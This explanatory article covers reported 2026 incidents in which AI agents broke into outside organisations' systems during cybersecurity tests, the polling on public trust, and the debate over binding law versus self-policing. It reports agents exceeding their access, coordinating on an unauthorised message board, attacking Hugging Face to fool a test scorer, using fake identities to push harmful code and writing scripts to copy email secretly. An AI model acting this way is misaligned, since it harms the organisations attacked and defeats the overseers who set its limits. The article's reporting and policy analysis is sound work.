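# Public trust in AI developers and calls for government oversight after reports of AI misbehaviour

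## The incidents, and how surveys measure the reaction

Public trust in AI developers is people's confidence that the companies building artificial intelligence (AI) will keep it safe and be honest when something goes wrong. Pollsters have asked about it for years. The question became more pressing in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each acknowledged that one of its AI systems had broken into an outside organisation's computers during testing. Politicians and company heads disagreed about what should happen next, and pollsters continued to survey the public.

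A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*, a news item from the law firm Pinsent Masons, describes frontier models as "the very latest AI models", which is roughly right, though a new model can also be small and cheap. A developer is a company that trains frontier models. An AI agent is a model with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that works on a task over many steps without a person directing each one. A developer can run thousands of agents at once from a single model.

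Oversight means supervision by an outsider with the power to inspect a developer, or to require or forbid particular actions. A company does not come under oversight in this sense by publishing an account of its own failure, however useful, or by inviting researchers in on its own terms.

### Four kinds of misbehaviour

Headlines about "rogue AI" cover at least four kinds of event, and a survey respondent who says AI is getting out of hand could be thinking of any of them.

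One kind of incident is misbehaviour in a constructed test, an artificial situation that researchers build to see what a model will do. These tests usually run in a sandbox, a computer environment closed off from everything else. In October 2026 the AI company Cohere said that Qwen3.8, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. Such a result is evidence about what the model might do elsewhere.

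Unauthorised action on real systems differs from misbehaviour within a test because it affects somebody outside the test. The best-known example is the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform where programmers store and share AI models and datasets. Nearly all the incidents of 2026 are of this kind, but the press easily confuses them with misbehaviour within a test because nearly all of them began as tests.

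A person who misuses an AI agent commits an old kind of crime with a new tool, but reports can differ on whether a person was directing the agent. In September 2026 Spain's data protection authority announced the first data breach that a victim had attributed to an AI agent. ITPro's *Spain says it has seen first AI agent hack* reports that hackers logged in to a company's system and deployed an agent there, which altered personal data and reached invoices. Help Net Security's *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent* (2026) reports that the agent acted on its own. The authority warned against drawing conclusions because everything it knew came from the affected company.

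An AI agent can give users harmful output without any break-in. In March 2026, a Meta employee asked an AI agent to analyse a colleague's technical question, and the agent posted an answer without permission. An engineer followed the incorrect advice, which exposed a large amount of company data to unauthorised staff for more than two hours. Meta confirmed the incident but denied that anyone had mishandled user data, according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*.

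The remedies differ by type of incident. Policing and access rules apply to misuse, and product liability applies to bad advice. Unauthorised actions by AI systems during testing happen inside the developer, often before there is a product to regulate.

### The disclosures of 2026

On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that its own models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of very hard cybersecurity problems, and had switched off the filters that normally stop a model from attempting dangerous work, to measure the most the models could do. It had intended the agents to work separately and offline. According to OpenAI's fuller account of 26 August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they reached the internet anyway, ran code on dozens of Hugging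 Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. By 19 July they also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says that its customers' data and its products were not harmed.

Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models independently of their developers, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and logs. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents were on an unauthorised message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

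The investigators also revised OpenAI's account of the motive. OpenAI had at first said the models were trying to get the answers to a test. The investigators believe the agents already had a way to produce the answers, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. In a shorter post of the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive humans. People polled in late July had therefore heard a simpler story than the one available a month later.

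This is the most detailed outside evidence on any of the incidents, but it has limits, most of which the investigators describe themselves. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public material, though the investigators state that it removed nothing important without a note in the text. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at about $400,000. The transcripts were so long that Wijk and colleagues gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The agreement did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate.

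On that last point, the damaging evidence came from OpenAI. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. But the leaders who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July did not understand what was happening, and the cybersecurity tests resumed. The headline of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) refers to these events.

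OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them Claude had broken into real systems, belonging to three organisations. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environment. In the most serious case, Claude got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another, it published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

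Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment, meaning its training to act as people intend. But Anthropic is judging itself, and some of its own evidence counts against that view. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on, although a newer internal model stopped when it realised the same thing. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports simply that Claude did not stop, which is true of Opus 4.7 but not of the newer model.

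The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, also had an incident. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise, 10 of which included unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, so the total is a poor guide to how often such actions occur. In the most serious case, an agent used several invented online identities to pressure the maintainer of a public software project to accept harmful code, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it concedes that it deliberately gave the agents internet access and was slow to reconsider the practice as models improved. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) dates AISI's announcement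 to 4 August.

A day later Meta confirmed a breach, Reuters reported in *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Unnamed sources had told Mann that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, altered the victim's internal systems and that Irregular was again the testing partner (*A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*).

In a case of the same type, Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three companies in May, and Irregular told Google at the end of July. Google made sure the three companies knew, but saw no need to tell the public because the model had stopped and done no damage. *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that Google confirmed the breaches in September, after the Wall Street Journal had found out. The same article also gives Irregular a central role in the Hugging Face break-in, whereas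 OpenAI describes a test it was running internally.

Outsiders also revealed several of OpenAI's later cases. In early September, Reuters reported that OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki forum, an episode the company had not disclosed (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). Later that month Transluce, an independent research group, documented attempts by OpenAI agents to extract data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and from two American sites. Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, then confirmed that an agent had opened non-public files in a statistics database of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and had written files to an internal server. AI Central's *The Tireless Threat* dates the activity to March at the latest and reports that OpenAI notified Australia on 10 September, three months after detecting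 it. These dates come from a newsletter, which is weaker evidence than a developer's own log.

By then OpenAI had begun to disclose incidents in batches. It disclosed six on 17 September under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). Four more followed on 16 October, involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them "critical" and took months to discover or disclose them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). On 18 November the company described an agent that had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them, so this was a near miss (Hindustan Times, *‘Significant loss of control’*).

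A resignation, a pause in training and a shelved release also reached the public as part of the same story in September, although they were not incidents. NDTV reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in the second week of the month with a warning that AI could kill all humans. Anthropic disclosed a fourth breach at about the same time. OpenAI, which had already halted some training for two weeks in the summer, then announced a wider pause covering its most capable models. The Press Trust of India traced the pause to an agent in training that got past the limits on its internet access on 20 September, while the Associated Press connected the pause with the probing of US government websites over the summer. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept within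 its authorised scope in internal tests.

In the order in which the public learned of them, the main events run as follows.

| Event (all 2026) | When it happened | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July (OpenAI) |
| Claude models breach three organisations | From April | 30 July (Anthropic) |
| Agents in UK government tests act against real people and projects | 25–28 July | 4 August (Anthropic) |
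| Meta model breaches a company | Before 5 August | 5 August (Reuters) |
| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki forum | Before September | Early September (MacDonald) |
| Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic | Second week of September | The same week |
| Gemini breaches three companies | May | 18 September (AI Central) |
| OpenAI agent opens non-public Medicare files | Between March and June (uncertain) | September (AI Central) |
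| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | After 20 September | 25–27 September |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | September | 28 September |
| Four more OpenAI incidents | Months earlier, for the two rated critical | 16 October (Forlini) |
| OpenAI agent writes scripts to copy email | A few weeks earlier | 18 November (Hindustan Times) |

The right-hand column is the one that matters for studying opinion, since people cannot react to a breach that is still secret. Hugging Face and AISI told the public within about a week. Anthropic's earliest breach stayed unknown for about three months and Google's for about four. The disclosures also came close together. A person interviewed on 25 July could have heard only about Hugging Face, while someone interviewed on 6 August could have heard about four separate cases. After the first few days, it is therefore hard to use any survey to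 attribute a change in opinion to one event.

The number of disclosures does not measure the number of incidents. Anthropic found its breaches through a search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure. METR has documented 44 cases across the major developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, but that count includes agents that faked results or acted against their users' intentions. Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, sued OpenAI on 16 November and alleged at least 80 cyber incidents at the company. No court has tested the claim, and OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found, The Vanguard USA reported. According to prosecutors cited by Inc. Russia, OpenAI had notified dozens of organisations of intrusions by its agents, and most of those cases had never become public.

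### How to read a poll

Pollsters question a sample of people to estimate how a whole population would answer. For a random sample, they draw from a nearly complete list, such as one of postal addresses, so that every adult has a known chance of being selected. This is slow and expensive, and most of the people selected decline to take part. An online panel is a group of people who have agreed to answer surveys from time to time. Some firms recruit panel members by random invitation, while others accept volunteers. A volunteer panel can supply a thousand responses within a day or two of a news story, but its weakness in polls about AI is that people who sign up for online surveys may well know more about the technology and use it more than the general public.

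Pollsters usually correct a lopsided sample by weighting. Suppose that adults under 30 make up 20% of the population but only 100 of the 1,000 people in a poll. The pollster counts each of the 100 as two people and each of the other 900 as 0.89 of a person. If 60% of the young and 80% of the rest favour some rule, the raw result is 78% and the weighted result is 76%. Weighting reduces precision (these 1,000 interviews are about as precise as 900 unweighted ones), and it corrects only for characteristics the pollster has measured. If a sample has the right mix of ages but too many technology enthusiasts, weighting by age won't correct the imbalance.

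Even a perfect random sample will miss the true figure by a little, through the luck of the draw. Pollsters express this sampling error as a 95% margin of error. For a share *p* in a sample of *n* people the formula is

margin = 1.96 × √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

The standard error, the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, measures how far sample results typically differ from the true figure. About 95% of samples give a result within 1.96 standard errors of that figure. If *p* = 0.5 and *n* = 1,000, then *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* is 0.25/1,000, or 0.00025. Its square root is 0.0158, and 1.96 times that is 0.031, or about 3 percentage points. A result of 50% is therefore consistent with a true figure from 47% to 53%.

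The margin of error is largest when opinion is evenly split, and at *p* = 0.8 it falls to 2.5 points. Because *n* is under the square root, a pollster must question four times as many people to halve the margin. Subgroups have larger margins. If 250 of the 1,000 respondents are Republicans, the margin for Republicans alone is about 6 points. In a forced choice, where respondents must pick between two statements, the lead of one answer over the other also has a margin of about 6 points for the full sample when opinion is evenly split, because each person who switches lowers one side's count by one and raises the other's by one.

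The difference between two polls includes the sampling error of both. For two samples of 1,000, each with a margin of error of 3.1 points, the margin on the change is the square root of 3.1² + 3.1², or 4.4 points, so a rise from 50% to 54% could be chance. These margins assume random sampling. Firms that poll volunteers often publish a margin anyway, but it excludes the error that comes from who volunteers. Margins of error also exclude the effect of a question's wording, which can be larger than the sampling error.

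This is why pollsters use tracking questions, which they repeat in the same words to new samples over time. The results are useful only alongside their field dates, the days on which the interviews took place. A poll published on 25 July with field dates of 10–14 July records opinion before the public had heard of the Hugging Face break-in. To isolate the effect of that disclosure, a pollster would have needed to ask a tracking question shortly before 16 July and again between 21 July, when OpenAI admitted its part, and 30 July, when Anthropic's news came out.

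## Binding law or self-policing: what each side concludes from the incidents

The people polled in 2026 were judging a dispute that politicians, researchers and company heads had already begun. One camp wants binding law that a regulator or a court can enforce against developers. The other would rely mainly on self-policing, in which developers choose and enforce their own safety measures, and would accept at most a narrow law against the gravest dangers. Both camps cite the same incidents, and a few people support elements of both approaches. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, for example, has asked for legislation and has also signed a voluntary accord with the White House.

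### The argument for binding law

The argument has four steps:

1. Developers themselves say that their systems could cause a catastrophe.
2. The incidents show that developers cannot reliably contain those systems.
3. Competition punishes a developer that slows down alone.
4. An outside body therefore needs the power to inspect developers and to stop them.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, compares AI companies' pursuit of superintelligence (AI that exceeds human intelligence) to Russian roulette because, by the companies' own account, success could well end human life (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). According to the same article, Amodei has put the chance of a very bad outcome at one in four, and Elon Musk of xAI has spoken of "civilization destruction". Anthropic's leaked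 prospectus for selling shares to the public warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

These warnings are weaker evidence than they sound. Lawyers list every risk they can think of in a prospectus because investors can sue over one the company left out, and Amodei's one-in-four estimate is a personal judgement. But the case for inspection does not depend on that estimate being right. If the companies believe their warnings, they are imposing a risk on people who never agreed to it, and if they are exaggerating, the public needs someone independent to find that out.

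In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects Russell's roulette comparison, objecting to the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the risk depends on how carefully developers train and test their models, and on whether they are willing, or required, to hold a model back. If the chance of disaster is fixed, the only safe course is not to develop AI, but if care can lower it, a law should require that care.

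The incidents are better evidence about containment, since four developers had to acknowledge break-ins by their models. One objection is that OpenAI had deliberately switched off its models' usual filters, and that little harm followed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) accepts that the Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. But he fears that within six to 12 months, a group of agents that is just as badly aligned but more capable could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

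That forecast concerns future models, and the events of July do not establish it. They do show that containment failed at several companies, sometimes for mundane reasons such as Anthropic's misunderstanding with a contractor about internet access. People who make the same sort of mistake would also be handling more capable models. Nat Purser, whose organisation campaigns for compulsory audits of frontier developers, told the Associated Press that supervision is also becoming harder because the models' behaviour is increasingly difficult to understand.

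An invented example shows how competition can discourage safety testing. Suppose two developers share a market worth 100. If both spend three extra months on safety tests, or neither does, each gets 50. If only one does, it gets 30 and its rival gets 70. Each company therefore does better by skipping the tests, whether its rival tests (70 instead of 50) or not (50 instead of 30). So both skip them and get 50 each, the same as if both had tested, but their models are less safe. A rule that binds both companies gets the tests done without either losing market share.

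The real market is somewhat less harsh. OpenAI paused training twice and shelved a release even though no rule bound its competitors. In his November essay, Amodei describes a "race to the top" in which good practices spread because they attract staff. When candidates join Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon take an interest in it. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some candidates just say what they think Anthropic wants to hear, and considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate".

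OpenAI's pauses also came after public failures. Basu reports that on 29 September, only days after the second pause began, the company unveiled products meant to make AI more persistent and independent. A developer can evidently slow down alone for a while, particularly after an embarrassment. It is much less clear that one could do so for a year while its rivals carried on, and Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two.

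Supporters of binding law agree more on the need for an outside body than on its powers. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told an audience in Bangkok that the toys he buys for his children face more regulation than the AI he works on, AFP reported. Rao (2026), in *Calls for AI regulation grow as experts warn of dystopian future*, reports that one of the researchers often called the godfathers of AI argued in the Financial Times for treating AI like medicine, aviation and nuclear energy. A drug company must show that its product is safe before selling it, so treating AI the same way would require developers to prove safety instead of requiring the government to prove danger.

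Senator Elizabeth Warren concludes more generally that Congress must pass laws because technology billionaires cannot be relied on to police themselves. Her example in the Associated Press article was the conduct of Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, which supports her distrust but is not evidence about whether AI agents escape. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work on governance at OpenAI, would require developers to post details of their training runs in a public database so that academics, auditors and rival companies could watch for trouble as it happened, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site.

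Senator Bernie Sanders goes further than any of them. In September, he and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence. Alex Sobel, a Labour member of the British Parliament, introduced a similar bill that defines superintelligence as a system that could "disempower state authorities". Such a ban has to take effect before the system exists, so it would need inspectors as much as the moderates' proposals do, to judge from a weaker model what its successor could do.

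### What the employees and Amodei ask for

People often cite the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) as proof that the industry's own staff want regulation. In it, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies warned that AI might soon automate AI research and so advance faster than anyone could understand or control. They wrote that no company or country wants to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together do not exist. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

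The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The headline *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) overstates their request. They asked for the means to slow down later, not for a slowdown now or for any particular law. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who has since left, added that he would like the companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who hoped the tools would not become excessive. It also quotes Danny Sawyer of Google, who thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis.

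The letter is therefore strong evidence that insiders worry about the speed of AI development and the competition that stops them from slowing down, but it does little to show that they want a regulator with the power to shut their companies down. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the letter, and companies seldom welcome a proposal they expect to harm them.

Amodei's September essay is more definite. He gives two reasons for changing his mind about speed. First, he writes that AI has been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because it increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second is the attack on Hugging Face, which he urges every developer to treat as though it had happened to them. He uses "pacing" to mean taking enough time to align and safeguard models, with outsiders confirming that a company has done so, rather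 than halting training.

Amodei proposes three steps, and each involves governments:

- Every frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access of the kind its employees have, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and asked governments to require it of the others.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. Amodei warns that some agreements between competitors would be legally difficult without government support.
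- The United States and other democracies try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously the problem of checking that everyone complies.

In November he added an outline for legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and include broader measures to control the pace of frontier AI development. He wrote that Anthropic had by then begun working with embedded evaluators.

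Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. But he points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public, and he asks why anyone should let the industry regulate itself. A conflict of interest does not make a proposal wrong, and embedded evaluators would burden Anthropic as well as its rivals. The conflict matters more when Anthropic drafts the law itself, as it began to do in October.

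### The White House accord and the case for self-policing

The Trump administration has chosen self-policing. On 29 September 2026, the president and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces its main clauses. Each company promises controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to ensure that the models do not hack into systems. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses them separately. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

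The accord is voluntary and creates no legal duty, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. It appoints no common auditor and prescribes no testing method, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories wrote that it may make sense to turn its steps into laws or regulations, and Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility", Basu reports.

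The accord addresses a real failure at OpenAI, whose leaders did not understand in July what one of their own teams had seen in May. An internal team that checked the controls and reported to a board committee might have prevented this. But none of the four layers requires a company to notify the public, the government or the victim. Google saw no need to announce its model's break-ins, and it could have kept every promise in the accord without announcing them.

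Supporters of self-policing have some good evidence from the summer. Anthropic searched its own test runs and published what it found, while OpenAI let in outside investigators and paused training. No regulator ordered any of this, and a statute would have taken far longer. Amodei wants companies to set standards together while legislators work, because laws take time and AI is advancing quickly, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

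The developers did investigate themselves, some of them thoroughly, but usually after someone else had given them a reason to, which counts against them. Hugging Face raised the alarm before OpenAI did, Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI's admission, and Google confirmed its breaches only after a newspaper had found out about them. Basu also notes that on the day of the accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacking began.

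A regulator would not necessarily have noticed the incidents sooner. Victims, journalists and independent researchers discovered most of them without legal powers. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which has more technical expertise than most public bodies, lost control of agents in its own tests. But a regulator could have the power to demand records from a company that prefers to say nothing.

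Huang made a commercial argument at the White House that safety and innovation do not conflict, because companies earn trust through safety. This argument works best when the people at risk are also the customers. The victim of the July attack was another company, which could not punish OpenAI by cancelling a subscription. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) reports that Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, had argued in July that the risks will remain until something changes companies' incentives.

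### Whether slowing down helps China

Trump's main objection to a slowdown is that China would overtake the United States. "Whoever wins AI wins," he has said, as quoted by Business Standard. Many in his administration also fear that a pause would crash a stock market that depends heavily on AI, according to The Week's *Could regulations reduce the risk from Artificial Intelligence?* (2026).

Several supporters of regulation accept much of this. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants America to use its lead while protecting it by restricting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, guarding against the theft of models, and acting against unauthorised distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the output of a better one. The employees want an international arrangement,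 since they regard rivalry between countries as the same problem as rivalry between companies. Clark maintains that China is not opposed to regulation, but according to the same AFP report, Anthropic's call for an international slowdown that included Chinese companies had so far produced no results.

The strength of the objection depends on what the law requires. It is strong against a long halt by the United States alone, and nobody has shown that China would stop as well. It is much weaker against a duty to report a break-in or to admit an inspector, either of which would take little of a developer's time. An inspector with the power to stop a dangerous model falls between these cases. The setback to the developer would depend on how often the inspector used that power, and on whether the model would otherwise have caused a disaster that set the developer back further.

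### The fear that a president would abuse the power

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, raised a different objection after the November midterm elections. It argued that any power to shut down models would fall to an executive branch likely to use it arbitrarily. People use the same model for research, political campaigns and riskier purposes. An official with the power to shut it down for safety reasons could also do so because it produces content the president dislikes.

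Anthropic's own experience is the main evidence. The administration banned the company from the Pentagon in February and in June forced it to suspend its most advanced models, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that Anthropic halted access to two models on 12 June because of US export controls and restored it on 1 July, the day after the government lifted the controls. The episode shows that the executive can already stop a frontier model for almost three weeks, using a power that Congress did not design for the purpose, though the dates alone do not establish whether the government had a sound security reason.

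For that reason, the objection does not really support having no law, and Cato wants Congress to pass a narrow one. A single named agency would have to persuade a judge before it could shut a model down, with a faster procedure for emergencies. The criteria would be explicit, and the government would have to prove that the model was dangerous. Drug regulation puts the burden of proof on the company instead. This difference may matter more than any other detail, because whoever carries the burden loses when neither side can prove its case within a few days.

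The worry about censorship is serious for a chatbot that millions of people use to read and write about politics, but it hardly applies to an unreleased model in a developer's cybersecurity test. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were working inside such a test. Congress could require the government to show more proof to withdraw a public product than to suspend an internal experiment.

Cato also suggests relying on tort law, the rules under which people sue for harm. A company is normally liable when an employee harms someone in the course of its business, but Cato says this rule does not apply when an AI agent does. Liability would make developers pay for damage that now falls on others, and would give them a reason to spend more on containment without requiring officials to approve models in advance. But developers would pay only after the harm, which suits a break-in at another company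 better than the catastrophe Russell has in mind. Such a catastrophe might leave nobody to sue, and the damage would exceed what a company could pay.

Another way to keep the law narrow is to limit whom it covers. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed rules only for models that took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. The rules would apply only if the developer also had more than $500 million in AI revenue or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Those limits would spare universities and small firms.

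### A worked example: 50 people or a billion dollars

Anthropic confirmed in October that it was showing lawmakers a discussion draft, which sets numerical thresholds for catastrophic risk. As the Cato Institute quotes it, such a risk involves materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. Cato considers the exact figures open to debate but welcomes a threshold that is "clear-cut and black-and-white", arguing that grey areas give officials room to act unfairly.

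On their own, those words could refer to harm already done. A court would then count the casualties and losses, and the government could act only after a catastrophe. The July incident would fall far short of that test. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* notes that none of the known incidents caused casualties or destruction on anything like the required scale.

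The draft would let the government block a model that poses a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of harm on that scale, according to Politico, which obtained it. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's controls. CNA reports that independent evaluators who find such a risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing their assessment, and that the department, and no other part of the federal government, could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model.

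The July incident easily meets the requirement about the type of risk, because the agents escaped their controls and carried out a cyberattack. The scale requirement is harder to meet, because the actual damage was far less than a billion dollars. A government lawyer could argue that programmers everywhere download files from Hugging Face, so an intruder there could have done much wider damage. But the investigators believed that the agents focused mainly on their test's scorer.

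Imminence is the hardest requirement to meet. The botnet Amodei feared would cause damage hundreds of times above the threshold, but he expected agents to become capable of it six to 12 months after September. By his account, the July agents probably did not pose the imminent risk that his company's draft requires. The government's best evidence would have been that by 19 July, days after the attack, the agents also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. But a judge would still have had to believe that a billion-dollar disaster was close.

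Published accounts of the draft also specify how large the harm must be, but not how likely. Suppose evaluators see a 1% chance that a model will cause $200 billion in damage within a month. The expected loss is $2 billion (0.01 × $200 billion), twice the $1 billion threshold. A judge who reads "imminent risk" as probable harm would not suspend the model, but one who goes by expected loss would.

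Critics who read the full text found further hurdles. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi quotes Nathan Calvin, who says the agency would have to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and the court would have to consider the harm to the developer. Calvin thinks the draft could make it harder than it is now to stop a dangerous model, because it would also take away powers that state courts have. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called it "a pretty reasonable AI safety bill", though weaker than a rival bill in the House of Representatives. He could see why someone who distrusts the executive might want to limit its emergency powers, even if they take safety seriously.

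Mother Jones objects that the government could not regulate a model likely to kill only a few people, and that the draft omits other harms such as fraud. The objection about fraud is fair, but the first is overstated. The threshold determines when the government may block a model, and developers would have to test their models, publish findings and accept independent evaluation whether or not a model met the threshold. Anthropic's spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies".

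Roll Call describes a federal bill that also uses 50 people and $1 billion but refers to a "foreseeable and material risk", with no mention of imminence. In that bill, the threshold determines which dangers a large developer must cover in its published safety plan. The July incident would fit the bill's definition of risk much better, since a developer could reasonably foresee a more damaging repetition. A high threshold matters less in a rule about planning than in a rule about when anyone may intervene.

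Cato's wish for a black-and-white test is therefore difficult to combine with prevention. Deaths and financial losses are easy to count afterwards, but deciding whether a disaster is foreseeable and imminent takes judgement, which brings back the grey area Cato wanted to remove. Congress could instead base the power on conduct and let a judge briefly suspend a model once its agents have broken into a system outside the developer's control. Server logs could prove the break-in, and the July agents would have met the test on the first day. A model that had gained unauthorised access to someone else's website but done nothing there would also meet it, so the judge would still need some discretion to let minor cases go.

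## The argument that oversight comes too late

Supporters of binding law and supporters of self-policing disagree about who should restrain AI developers, but both assume that somebody still can. Others think the time for oversight has passed, or will pass before any government acts.

"Too late" can mean several things. One is that a new law cannot prevent harm that has already happened, such as the theft of credentials from Hugging Face. But a law could still make OpenAI pay for the damage or require it to warn other victims.

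Another claim is that legislation will come too late to prevent the next incidents, which is probably right in the United States. John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, said in September 2026 that an AI bill "would be impossible" before the November midterm elections and probably in the weeks after them, as Everett and Gold report in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (2026). But developers can prevent some incidents without a new law, for example by repairing faulty test environments.

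The most serious claim is that it is too late to prevent an irreversible loss of control, in which people permanently lose the ability to correct AI systems or shut them down. The incidents of 2026 fell well short of this. Whether such a loss can still be prevented depends on models that do not exist yet, so the incidents are only indirect evidence. If Congress cannot act by Christmas, it may be too late to prevent the next break-in, but that is almost no evidence that it is too late to prevent a permanent loss of control.

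### Who says "already" and who says "soon"

Most of the prominent warnings are that it will soon be too late for oversight. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, gave the best-known deadline at a private Senate briefing convened by Bernie Sanders on 16 September 2026. The announced speakers also included the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack (Stan, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, 2026). Asked how long lawmakers had to act, Hinton replied, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year" (NDTV Profit, *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act*, 2026).

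Hinton said that superintelligence was once expected to be 30 or 50 years away, and that many researchers now expect it in only a few. He also said that AI had begun to design better AI. He called the July break-in a "little Chernobyl" and urged lawmakers to slow AI development. None of this explains why he chose one year rather than three, so his figure is better evidence of his worry than of the actual deadline.

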